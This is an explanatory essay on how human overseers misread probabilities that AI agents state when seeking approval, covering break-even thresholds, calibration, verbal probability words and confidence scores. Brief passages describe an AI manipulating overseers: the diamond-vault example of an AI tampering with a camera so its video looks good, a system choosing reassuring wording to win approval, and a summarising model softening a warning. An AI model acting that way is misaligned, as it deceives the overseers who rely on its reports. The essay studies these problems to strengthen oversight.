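# How people misread probabilities given by AI systems

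## Deciding on an AI's proposal from a stated probability

AI systems now edit software, move money and run commands on other people's computers. Many of them ask a person for approval before taking a risky step, and some estimate how likely the step is to succeed or do harm. The person must then decide whether to approve the step based on that estimate. Decades of research on weather forecasts, medical tests and gambles show that people misread probabilities in consistent ways, so even an honest and accurate estimate can lead to a bad decision. People attach different meanings to words like "unlikely", lose track of what a percentage refers to, neglect how common a problem is to begin with, treat small risks as zero, and give too much weight to answers that sound confident.

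An AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself) might propose deleting old files from a company's server and state a 1% probability of harm. The overseer reads the number, forms a belief about how dangerous the deletion is, and approves or rejects it. The log usually records the 1% and the decision, but not what the overseer took 1% to mean.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who wants an AI agent to repair a fault in a login service and asks for the chance of success. The estimate is 72% before work begins, 78% midway, and 92% from an agent that reviews the finished repair. Another agent, asked to look for bugs, still gives 85%, but the repair fails.

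In other designs, a separate system makes the estimate instead of the agent that does the work. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail AI that estimates the probability that a proposed action will lead to harm. If the probability crosses a threshold, which someone still has to choose, the guardrail raises a warning or blocks the action.

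### The break-even probability

Suppose that approval brings a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if harm occurs, and that rejection changes nothing and so has a value of zero. Write p for the probability of harm. Then:

expected value of approving = (1 − p) × B − p × L = B − p × (B + L)

Approving beats rejecting when this is above zero, that is, when

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which approving and rejecting have equal expected value. It depends only on the stakes, so an overseer can work it out before seeing any estimate.

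Suppose an AI proposes an action that earns $1,000 if it works and loses $199,000 if it does harm. The break-even probability of harm is 1,000 / 200,000, or 0.5%. At a 1% risk, a thousand such approvals would bring on average 990 gains and ten losses, for a net loss of $1 million, or $1,000 per approval. At a 0.1% risk, they would bring 999 gains and one loss, for a net gain of $800 per approval. Each additional tenth of a percentage point of risk lowers the expected value of approving by $200, so an overseer who treats both 1% and 0.1% as just "very unlikely" cannot tell the bad proposal from the good one.

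Medicine has the same rule. Under Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) re-examine in *The threshold model revisited*, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the formula above with "disease" in place of "no harm" and H in place of L. Doctors have made little use of the model because its thresholds look implausible compared with the ones they use in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues attribute part of the gap to people not maximising expected value, and part to the model leaving out how much a given patient minds one outcome compared with another. That omission is easy to fix. If an overseer counts each dollar of harm double, L becomes $398,000 and the break-even probability of harm drops to about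 0.25%.

The formula treats the probability p and the loss L as separate quantities, so an event that goes into both is counted twice. An overseer makes a similar mistake by reducing L "because it probably won't happen" and then multiplying by a small p, which already accounts for the low probability.

The value of a stated probability depends on whether it can move the decision across the break-even point. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, work through the case of someone deciding whether to salt a parking lot. The person loses 100 points if an unsalted lot freezes and 10 points for salting needlessly, so the break-even chance of frost is 10/110, about 9% (they put it at 10%). The expected low is 5°C every night, but the spread around it varies, so the chance of frost is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%. A perfectly rational person who sees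 only the expected temperature never salts and loses 7.96 points a night on average. One who sees the spread salts on the two riskier kinds of night, even though frost is unlikely on all four, and loses an average of 5.69.

The break-even rule maximises the average result, but when harms are rare and severe, an overseer may care more about avoiding a ruinous total. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, examines a warning system for an event that occurs on one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the damage. Average monthly losses are lowest when the system gives false alarms on 8% of the harmless days. Minimising the worst monthly totals requires false alarms on 23% of those days, and the difference between the two rates grows as the event gets rarer. By the same logic, an overseer who could not absorb a $199,000 loss has reason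 to reject some actions that the break-even rule would allow.

### Calibration, discrimination and base rate

The arithmetic so far takes p as correct. Whether an AI's numbers deserve that depends on two separate properties, and both are easiest to see against the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the relevant group of cases before anything is known about the case at hand. If 100 of every 10,000 actions that an agent proposes would do harm, the base rate of harm is 1%. (Bayes' rule gives the way to combine a base rate with evidence about the particular case.)

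Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it gives 80% turn out true. Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate true cases from false ones. The table shows three imaginary AI systems that rate the same 10,000 actions. The stakes are the same as in the $1,000 example, and the overseer follows the break-even rule exactly.

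| What the system states | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Overseer approves | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every action | Yes | No | None | $0 |
| 0.1% for 9,000 actions (9 harmful), 9.1% for the other 1,000 (91 harmful) | Yes | Yes | 9,000 | +$7.2 million |
| 0.01% and 0.4% for the same two groups | No | Yes | All 10,000 | −$10 million |

The system that always gives 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between actions. The system whose numbers are too low ranks the actions as well as the good system, yet it leads to the worst outcome. Its fault is easier to fix, because anyone with a record of past cases can use it to correct the numbers, for example by replacing 0.4% with 9.1%. Relabelling can't make the first system rank the actions, because it gives them all the same number.

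Kaddour and colleagues found both faults, poor calibration and weak discrimination, in coding agents built on three models that were at the frontier at the start of 2026. On 100 software tasks, agents that reviewed a finished repair estimated its chance of success at 73% on average when the true rate was 35% (GPT-5.2-Codex), 77% when it was 22% (Gemini 3 Pro), and 61% when it was 27% (Claude Opus 4.5). They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agents scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, respectively. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction that maps stated probabilities onto observed success rates cut the average gap between them from 42 percentage points to 1. The correction did not improve discrimination, so an engineer who saw the corrected numbers would learn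 little beyond the base rate.

Training can improve both calibration and discrimination. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to state at every step how likely it was to finish its task, rewarding it according to how close the probability came to the actual outcome. On simulated household tasks, the average calibration gap fell from 42 percentage points to under 12. When Hathidara trained the same model on recordings of past attempts in three environments, discrimination rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The aim was to decide when an agent should carry on and when it should hand over to a person. The trained agent could tell from the outset which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, so an overseer who treats its stated probability as a judgment of the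 attempt in progress reads too much into it.

### Wrong estimates, misreadings and bad weighing

When an approval is a mistake and not just unlucky, the error may come from a wrong estimate, a misreading of the estimate, or a failure to weigh the stakes. Suppose an action with the stakes above has a true risk of 1%. If the AI states 0.1%, the estimate is wrong, and even an overseer who reads it correctly and weighs the stakes will approve. If the AI states 1% and the overseer takes that to mean "practically never", the overseer has misread a correct estimate. An overseer may also understand that 1% means one time in a hundred and still approve, having never weighed the $1,000 against the $199,000. These errors need different remedies, because training the AI to estimate better will not correct a misreading, and a clearer display will not help an overseer who has not thought about the stakes.

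Estimates can also err towards caution. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports that in simulations with the guardrail design, estimates tended to overstate an action's harm, so useful work is lost. At some settings, though, they usually understated the harm of the dangerous actions.

A record of approvals alone cannot show whether people misread a probability or weighed it badly, since many different beliefs lead to the same approval. Wu and colleagues offer a way to separate the causes when an experiment also asks people for their beliefs. They compare actual scores with those of an ideal decision-maker and divide the shortfall into belief loss and optimization loss. Belief loss arises when people do not respond differently to displays that carry different information. Optimization loss arises when people do not turn the information they took in into the best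 response. Someone who consistently reads 1% as 10% still tells the displays apart, so this misreading counts as optimization loss. Wu and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment by Kale and colleagues, in which participants looked at charts, decided whether to pay for a new player in a fantasy sports game, and stated a probability about the scores. The decisions were close to the best that the information allowed, but the stated probabilities were much worse until Wu and colleagues corrected them for systematic error. People had evidently taken in much of the information in the charts but struggled to express it as a number, so the beliefs people report may not match the ones they hold.

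When people can also judge the case themselves, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) further divides the loss into the part that comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the part that comes from failing to recognize the cases where the AI's judgment is better than their own.

Making an AI's probabilities more accurate does little by itself to bring people's decisions in line with them, according to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 150 people a series of rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people played loan officers and saw an AI's forecasts of repayment. Some participants saw a model's raw probabilities and others saw calibrated ones. Calibration cut the average error in the rain forecasts from about 9 percentage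 points to under 1, but people's choices tracked the probabilities about as loosely as before. Choices followed the probabilities more closely when the researchers further adjusted the calibrated figures for the way people seem to weigh probabilities, giving too little weight to high ones and too much to low ones. If people treat 90% as though it were 80%, the adjusted display shows 90% when the true figure is 80%. The study does not establish whether people misread the probabilities or understand them but weigh them wrongly. It also measured how closely people followed the model, not how well they decided.

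*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes the general point that an AI's stated probability both describes the model and affects whoever reads it. In its experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, and practised with a classifier that was right 94% of the time. Some saw well-calibrated probabilities, which for such an accurate classifier are mostly close to 0% or 100%. Others saw more cautious probabilities that understated its reliability. When tested later without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities had become better calibrated, with their calibration error down by about a third. The study concerns learning rather than approving proposals, but it shows that the best-calibrated probabilities are not always the most helpful to the reader.

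### Eliciting latent knowledge

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has mostly focused on getting systems to report truthfully. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It searches through plans too complicated for a person to follow, predicts what the security camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that tampers with the camera can produce a perfect-looking video even if the diamond is gone. To predict that video, the model must in some sense register the tampering, so Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

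People can check the reporter's answers only in simple cases. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the model has worked out gives the same answers as one that computes what a person watching the video would believe, so training may produce either. In *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the work, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

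The problem remains open. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof assumes that training does not favour some equally capable agents over others, and it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals.

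A truthful report helps only if its reader understands it, and its usefulness also depends on how the question was asked. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest when it is the one the agent considers most probable. By that definition, an agent that puts the risk of harm at 1% is honest if it answers "no" when asked whether the action will do harm. If the action gains $1,000 when it does no harm and loses $199,000 when it does, an overseer who approves it because of that "no" loses $1,000 on average. To do better, the overseer has to ask for the probability and recognize that 1% is twice the break-even risk of 0.5%.

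## Words such as "likely" and "unlikely"

An AI system that estimates a 5% chance of data loss may tell the overseer only that "data loss is unlikely." The overseer then has to guess how large the risk is, and might arrive at 2%, 15% or 30%. "Unlikely" is a verbal probability, a word or phrase that states likelihood without a number. The system translates its estimate into the word, and the reader translates the word into a belief. If the two translations don't match, an accurate estimate produces a wrong belief. The mistake is hard to notice because the system and the reader are using the same word. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, call this an illusion of communication, in which people assume that everyone else understands these words as they do.

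### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback because he had thought the phrase meant much lower odds.

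Kent then put the same question to his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording, as he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had worked over the text together without noticing that they disagreed about its main claim. The gap was wide enough to change decisions. If a precaution prevents the damage from an attack and costs half as much as that damage, it is worth buying when the chance of attack is 80%, but not when it is 20%.

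Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's article, reports a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

### Stable averages, scattered readers

Later research seemed more encouraging. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, brought together 20 studies in which students, doctors, science writers and others put numbers on 52 expressions. The average for most expressions differed only modestly between studies, so Mosteller and Youtz thought an agreed code might work. They also found that, roughly, adding "very" halves a word's distance from the nearer end of the scale, while negating the word halves that distance and moves it to the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points short of 100%, then "very likely" means about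 85%, "unlikely" about 15% and "very unlikely" about 7.5%.

The average numbers people assign to these words also seem to change little over time. *Perception of Probability Words* (Fagen-Ulmschneider, 2019) reports a survey of 123 people, conducted through social media. Their answers looked much like those from the mid-twentieth century. Nearly everyone picked numbers ending in 0 or 5.

Readers can disagree widely about what a word means even when their average interpretation is stable across surveys. If half of all readers take "unlikely" to mean 5% and the other half take it to mean 35%, the average in every large survey will be near 20%, a figure that no reader has in mind. An overseer is a single reader, so the spread of interpretations matters more than the average.

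Budescu and colleagues measured the spread with 13 sentences from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The panel defines "very likely" as above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. For each sentence, 223 volunteers gave the probability they thought the panel intended and the lowest and highest values it might have meant.

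When people saw no definitions, only 6% of the ranges they gave for these four terms fell wholly inside the panel's range, 30% fell wholly outside it, and the rest overlapped it in part. This is a strict test, since someone who places "very likely" between 85% and 95% counts as only partly consistent. The 30% is more worrying, because those ranges had no number in common with the panel's. Readers pulled the terms towards the middle of the scale, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. People in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages, showed the same pull towards 50%. When a system warns of a rare harm, this pull makes the risk look larger to an overseer than the system meant, so the overseer rejects some actions worth approving.

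### Why "possible" divides readers

"Possible" was the exception in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis. It meant different things to different people, and Kent had already described two of its meanings. In one sense, it means only that something is neither certain nor ruled out. In a ten-horse race, it is possible that any horse will win, "even the one with three legs". In everyday speech, the word also stands for a fairly low probability, somewhere below 40%, 30% or 20%, and comes last in the series "certain, probable, possible". Speakers then add modifiers to raise that probability, as in "serious possibility" or "highly possible".

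*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, gives "possible" a range of 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Answers tend to cluster near zero and near 50%, so the average describes few readers. People who answer near zero may take "possible" to mean "not impossible", while those who answer near 50% may take it to mean "could go either way".

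Outcomes that vary in degree add a further complication. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) asked which outcomes people naturally attach to such words instead of asking for a percentage. People tend to use "possible" for the top of the range. If a faulty command could destroy anywhere from 10 to 10,000 files, the natural sentence is "it is possible to lose 10,000 files", which gives the overseer the worst case but not its probability.

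Kent proposed using "possible" only when nobody could estimate the odds, and never adding a modifier to it. An AI system that followed his rule would write "it is possible that this command deletes the backups" only when it had no estimate. But the rule works only if the overseer knows about it, because the sentence looks the same whether or not the system is following the rule.

### Negative wording, direction and severity

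People interpret "likely" and "unlikely" asymmetrically. If they treated the two words as exact opposites, the numbers they give for them would add up to 100%, but in the human averages drawn from Mosteller and Youtz's work, they add up to about 85%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz had found the same asymmetry in an earlier experiment, reported in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*. Positive expressions were closer to 50% in meaning than the corresponding negative ones, except in phrases built on "chance".

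The risk a reader infers can depend on whether an AI system describes an action's chance of success or its chance of failure. Suppose an overseer reads "likely" as 70% and "unlikely" as 15%. The overseer will infer a 30% chance of failure from "the migration is likely to succeed" but a 15% chance from "the migration is unlikely to fail". If the migration is worth running only when the chance of failure is below 20%, the overseer will reject it after reading the first statement and approve it after reading the second.

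Negative wording also makes people's readings less precise. Among people who read the climate sentences without definitions, 32% placed "very likely" wholly outside the panel's range, and 51% did so for "very unlikely". For plain "likely" and "unlikely", the figure was 18.5% for both. Some of the negative sentences contained a second negative, such as "very unlikely" followed by "will not continue". This might explain part of the problem, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

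Phrases also differ in direction, meaning which outcome they draw attention to. "There is a small chance of data loss" and "data loss is unlikely" could both stand for 5%, but the first draws attention to the loss happening and the second to it not happening. An overseer could read both as the same number and still look for a backup after the first but be ready to approve after the second. A system that seeks approval, or has picked up a habit of reassuring people, could therefore make approval more likely by choosing "unlikely", without misstating any probability.

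The severity of an outcome also changes how people read a probability word. In experiments that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that speakers soften bad news out of politeness, so listeners assume the real risk is higher than the word suggests. That assumption makes sense with a tactful doctor, but it leads people to overestimate the risk if an AI system chose its word without softening it.

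People who read a harm as more probable because it is severe count its severity twice, once in the probability and again in the size of the loss. For example, if an action gains $1,000 when it works and loses $9,000 when it does harm, approving it is worthwhile on average only if the probability of harm is below 10%. If "unlikely" stands for 5% in the system's report, approval is worth $500 on average. An overseer who reads "unlikely" as 15% because the loss is serious will reject the action and give up the $500. People also read the same word as a higher probability for frequent events than for rare ones.

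### How language models read the same words

Even readers who agreed on what "unlikely" means would misread a model that used the word for a different number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested for such differences in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), using 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model eleven expressions, ten times each, asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's human averages.

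The models' averages followed the human ones closely. The models put the words in the same order as people and placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people do. They rated most other words somewhat higher than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The upward shift was about 2 points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but this difference was borderline significant, and it was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

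An upward shift matters because it can lead an overseer to underestimate a risk, for example by taking "unlikely" to mean 15% when the model uses it for risks of around 25%. This assumes that a model uses the same scale to choose words as to read them. To test that, Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number and asked for a word, then gave it the word in a separate conversation and asked for a number. Each model did this 150 times.

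Some error is unavoidable because a few words cannot cover the whole scale. A model that uses only k evenly spaced values will miss by 25/k points on average, or about 1.7 points for 15 values. GPT-5.5 used 15 values and missed by 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.5 missed by 6.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. A model that ignored the question and always answered 50 would miss by 25, and four small models missed by more. People did well on a similar test, in which Reagan and colleagues had them convert words to numbers and numbers to words, and the results were highly consistent.

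An error of 4.5 points is small in the middle of the scale but large near the bottom, where a decision can depend on whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%. The test used only whole numbers, so it cannot show whether any model distinguishes 0.1% from 1% when it expresses them in words.

Models also treat opposites more symmetrically than people do. Their numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people. A model may therefore use "likely to succeed" and "unlikely to fail" almost interchangeably when its reader does not. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent across attempts but increased the differences between models. If a company switches assistants, the same word may then stand for a different probability.

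Results for older models were less encouraging. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024; journal version 2026) compared models with Fagen-Ulmschneider's 123 respondents on 17 expressions, and GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of them. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), Mayank Kejriwal gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for a probability of 80% when a human reader takes it to mean about 65%.

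Switching the prompt from English to Chinese changed GPT-4's typical answer for some expressions, by 10 points for "highly likely" and by 40 points for "we doubt". When the sentences were about "he" or "she" instead of a neutral subject, the models' answers varied less from one scenario to another, and for several expressions they did not vary at all. Kejriwal says this often happened when "he" became "she". But Tang and colleagues found almost no difference between male and female subjects, and Ballon, in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (2026), an article from Kejriwal's institute, attributes the effect to gendered words of either kind.

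Tang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to put raw data into words. For example, they listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked whether the next one was "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" below a given height. GPT-4 did better than guessing on all four of their consistency measures but fell well short of a perfect score on most of them, so some of the error arises when the model chooses a word, before anyone reads it.

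In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people and ten models what a speaker meant by sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". GPT-4's average answers were 4.6 points away from the average for the whole group of people, compared with 8.9 points for individual people. A model can therefore differ measurably from the typical human reading and still be closer to it than most people are. Training models to match the average reader would remove some of the error, but the larger part would remain because readers differ among themselves.

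### When a model passes on someone else's warning

An overseer often sees an AI's summary of a warning that came from a colleague or another AI. The summarising model has to interpret a word such as "likely" in the original warning, and its own opinion can bias that interpretation.

Belem and colleagues tested this by attaching the same expressions to statements that were plainly true or false. The question was still what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement should have made no difference. Across the six best models, the average answer was 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was almost 50 points. People showed a much smaller difference. With 400 more science statements, all but one of the models again gave significantly lower numbers for false statements.

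The effect also appears in ordinary writing. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two short passages with the same structure. In one, scientists found it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that they "conclude" it. In the other, scientists found it "probable" that early vaccination increases the chances of autism, and ChatGPT wrote only of a "possible link". Neither headline reported how sure the scientists in the passage were, although the model was right about the science both times and many readers would welcome the softer second headline.

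Suppose a checking system warns that a script will "possibly" erase the backups, and the model writing the summary believes the script is safe. If that model behaves like the models in this study, it will read the warning as weaker than it was and may pass on a milder one. The overseer then loses the checking system's independent opinion and has no way of knowing that. Quoting the original warning word for word avoids this problem. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

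### Published tables and printed ranges

One remedy is to define the words. Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first chose eleven phrases and attached odds to them, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and readers could not recover them from the words. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on a table of five bands. Some colleagues liked the table and pinned it to their walls. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that it gave language a false precision and that readers would miss that precision anyway. Kent gave up on printing the table in every estimate.

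Kent also applied his bands to a list of synonyms. Other organisations have since written their own tables, which differ from his. The table below compares his bands with the climate panel's.

| Term | Kent | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | about 87–99% | above 99% |
| Likely | about 63–87% | above 66% |
| Unlikely | about 20–40% | below 33% |

Kent's scheme and the panel's define some of the same words differently. "Virtually certain" includes a 95% probability only in Kent's scheme, and "unlikely" includes a 5% probability only in the panel's. If every AI developer published its own definitions, an overseer who used several systems would have to remember which definitions applied to each.

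Even a single table of definitions helps little. Budescu and colleagues showed one group of readers the panel's definitions and let them reopen the table at any time. The share of readers' ranges that fell wholly inside the panel's definitions rose from 6.1% to 13.5%. For "very unlikely", the term closest to the risks an overseer worries about most, the share wholly outside stayed at about half. These readers could easily check the definitions and were in a study about what the words mean, so a busy overseer with a help page would probably do no better.

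Readers interpret these words more accurately when the numerical range is printed beside the word every time, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", so that they don't have to remember the definition or click to see it. Budescu and colleagues proposed this format after testing it. It brought readings closer to the panel's definitions in all 24 countries and made the terms easier to tell apart. Part of that gain comes from the test's design, since a reader who sees "less than 10%" can give a correct answer by repeating it. The experiments measured how people interpreted the words and did not have them approve or reject anything.

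The choice of ranges matters too, because readers have less to unlearn when the definitions match their existing usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built a table from the numbers that readers already attach to the words and found it more effective than the panel's own.

But a range helps an overseer only if the break-even probability lies outside it. When an action could gain or lose the same amount, the break-even probability is 50%, and "unlikely (less than 33%)" tells the overseer enough. When the break-even probability is 0.5%, the panel's most extreme term, "exceptionally unlikely (less than 1%)", covers both a 0.1% risk, at which the overseer should approve the action, and a 0.9% risk, at which the overseer should reject it. Stronger language doesn't help, because people in Mosteller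 and Youtz's synthesis put "impossible" at 1% on average, which is twice the break-even risk. For such decisions, the system has to give the number.

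## What a percentage refers to

A percentage can be ambiguous. Suppose an AI agent proposes moving a company's 10,000 customer records to a new database and reports "90%". The overseer has to work out which of at least four things the 90% describes.

| What "90%" could mean | What follows for this move |
|---|---|
| The system was right on 90% of its test tasks | Little, since the figure is the same for every proposal |
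| There is a 90% chance that its plan is correct | A correct plan could still fail for other reasons |
| There is a 90% chance that the move succeeds | One chance in ten of failure |
| 90% of the records will arrive intact | About 1,000 damaged records |

Suppose the move gains $10,000 if every record arrives intact and loses $30,000 otherwise. Approving it makes money on average only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If 90% is the chance that the move succeeds, approving it gains $6,000 on average. If 90% is the share of records that will arrive intact, the company is certain to lose $30,000. If 90% is the chance that the plan is correct, the overseer also needs to know how often correct plans fail. Say that network faults or other mishaps spoil one correct plan in five, and that wrong plans always fail. The move then succeeds 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), and approving it loses $1,200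 on average.

### A 30% chance of rain

Weather forecasts have the same problem. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. To a meteorologist, it means that when conditions are like today's, rain follows on three days in ten. New York was the only city where a majority gave that answer. People in each of the European cities judged it the least appropriate of the interpretations offered. Their first choice was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and their second was that it would rain over 30% of the area.

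These readers understood the number but differed over its reference class, the set of things that the percentage counts, which could be days, hours or square kilometres. A forecast for a single day leaves the reference class out, so each reader supplies one. The choice affects what people should do. If 30% means that it will rain for 30% of the day, rain is certain, and someone planning an outdoor wedding would hire a tent. On the meteorologist's reading, they might go without one. Gigerenzer and colleagues concluded that forecasters should state the reference class.

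### What people take "85% confident" to mean

AI systems often attach a confidence score to an answer. The score is a number or label for how likely the answer is to be right. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, about designs that showed such scores. Some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or the proportion that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview without settling on one.

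Eight interviews can show that these interpretations exist but not how common each one is. The differences matter because, as Warren and colleagues point out, someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will probably check less than someone who reads it as "85% likely to be correct". Most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact, although a few objected that a percentage is vague if nobody explains what it measures.

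Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should explain what a score represents and how it was calculated. For the database, the agent could write "out of 100 moves like this one, I expect about 90 to finish with every record intact", which rules out the other three meanings in the table.

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways respondents checked answers. They were more likely to search online or look at the chatbot's sources.

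The researchers then ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Some screenshots had no indicator or only links to sources. The others also expressed high or low confidence, through a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or the wording of the answer.

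People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at an average of 3.77 on a five-point scale, and low-confidence answers at 3.62. That is a small difference for confidence levels as far apart as 85% and 30%. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so the chatbot's stated confidence affected readers' ratings roughly as much as whether the answer was correct. Readers initially trusted percentages less than any other format, even though the interviewees liked them.

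Once people learned whether the answer was correct, their trust depended overwhelmingly on that, and the kind of indicator they had seen no longer mattered. Trust fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence, though part of that drop may be because trust had started higher. The indicators did have some effect before people knew the outcome, which is when an overseer usually has to decide. But the experiment measured impressions of a chatbot and did not ask anyone to act on its answer. Each person also saw only one conversation, so no one could learn how often an "85%" from this chatbot turned out right.

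People can know what an accuracy figure refers to and still give it the wrong weight. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time and another 60%, but an overseer treats them as if they were right 90% and 65% of the time. The weaker system makes eight times as many errors as the stronger one, but the overseer acts as if it made three and a half times as many. The overseer then relies too little on the stronger system, rejecting correct advice, and too much on the weaker one, following wrong advice. On yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common, guessing is right half the time, so 60% accuracy is only 10 percentage points better than guessing.

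### The probability and the evidence behind it

"Out of 100 moves like this one" doesn't specify which moves count as like this one. Suppose that 950 of the company's last 1,000 database moves succeeded, but only 35 of the 50 that involved software this old. One system could accurately report 95% and another 70%. An overseer would normally prefer the smaller group because it is a closer match, but 50 cases give a much less precise estimate than 1,000. By a standard statistical calculation, the plausible range for the success rate is 56% to 81% for old software and about 93% to 96% for all moves.

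A probability and the strength of the evidence for it are separate pieces of information. Two systems might both give a 1% risk of harm, one based on 10,000 similar actions, of which 100 did harm, and the other based on very little evidence. If the overseer has to decide at once, the right decision is the same in both cases, but the difference in evidence matters when there is time to check.

The action in the earlier example gains $1,000 if it works and loses $199,000 if it does harm, so it breaks even at a 0.5% risk, and the overseer should reject it at 1%. But suppose the poorly supported 1% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, a risk of 0.1% if the backups are sound and 1.9% if they are not. An overseer who inspects the backups first can approve the action if they are sound, for an average gain of $800, and reject it if they are not. The inspection is therefore worth $400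 on average, before subtracting its cost. If the 1% comes from 10,000 cases and nothing distinguishes this action from the rest, looking further brings no such gain.

American intelligence analysts report the probability of an event in words and separately rate their "analytic confidence", which describes the support for the judgment. In the National Intelligence Council's scheme, high confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but lacks quality or corroboration. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that the sources have serious problems. An analyst can thus have high confidence that an attack is unlikely.

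Before the probability of an event was clearly distinguished from the strength of the evidence, analysts who doubted their evidence often just made the forecast sound less certain. A reader who sees "60%" in such a forecast cannot tell whether plentiful evidence points both ways or thin evidence points one way. The word "confidence" can still cause confusion, because an AI's confidence score is usually meant as the probability that an answer is right, while an intelligence analyst's "high confidence" describes the evidence. A system can signal weak evidence by giving a range instead of a single number.

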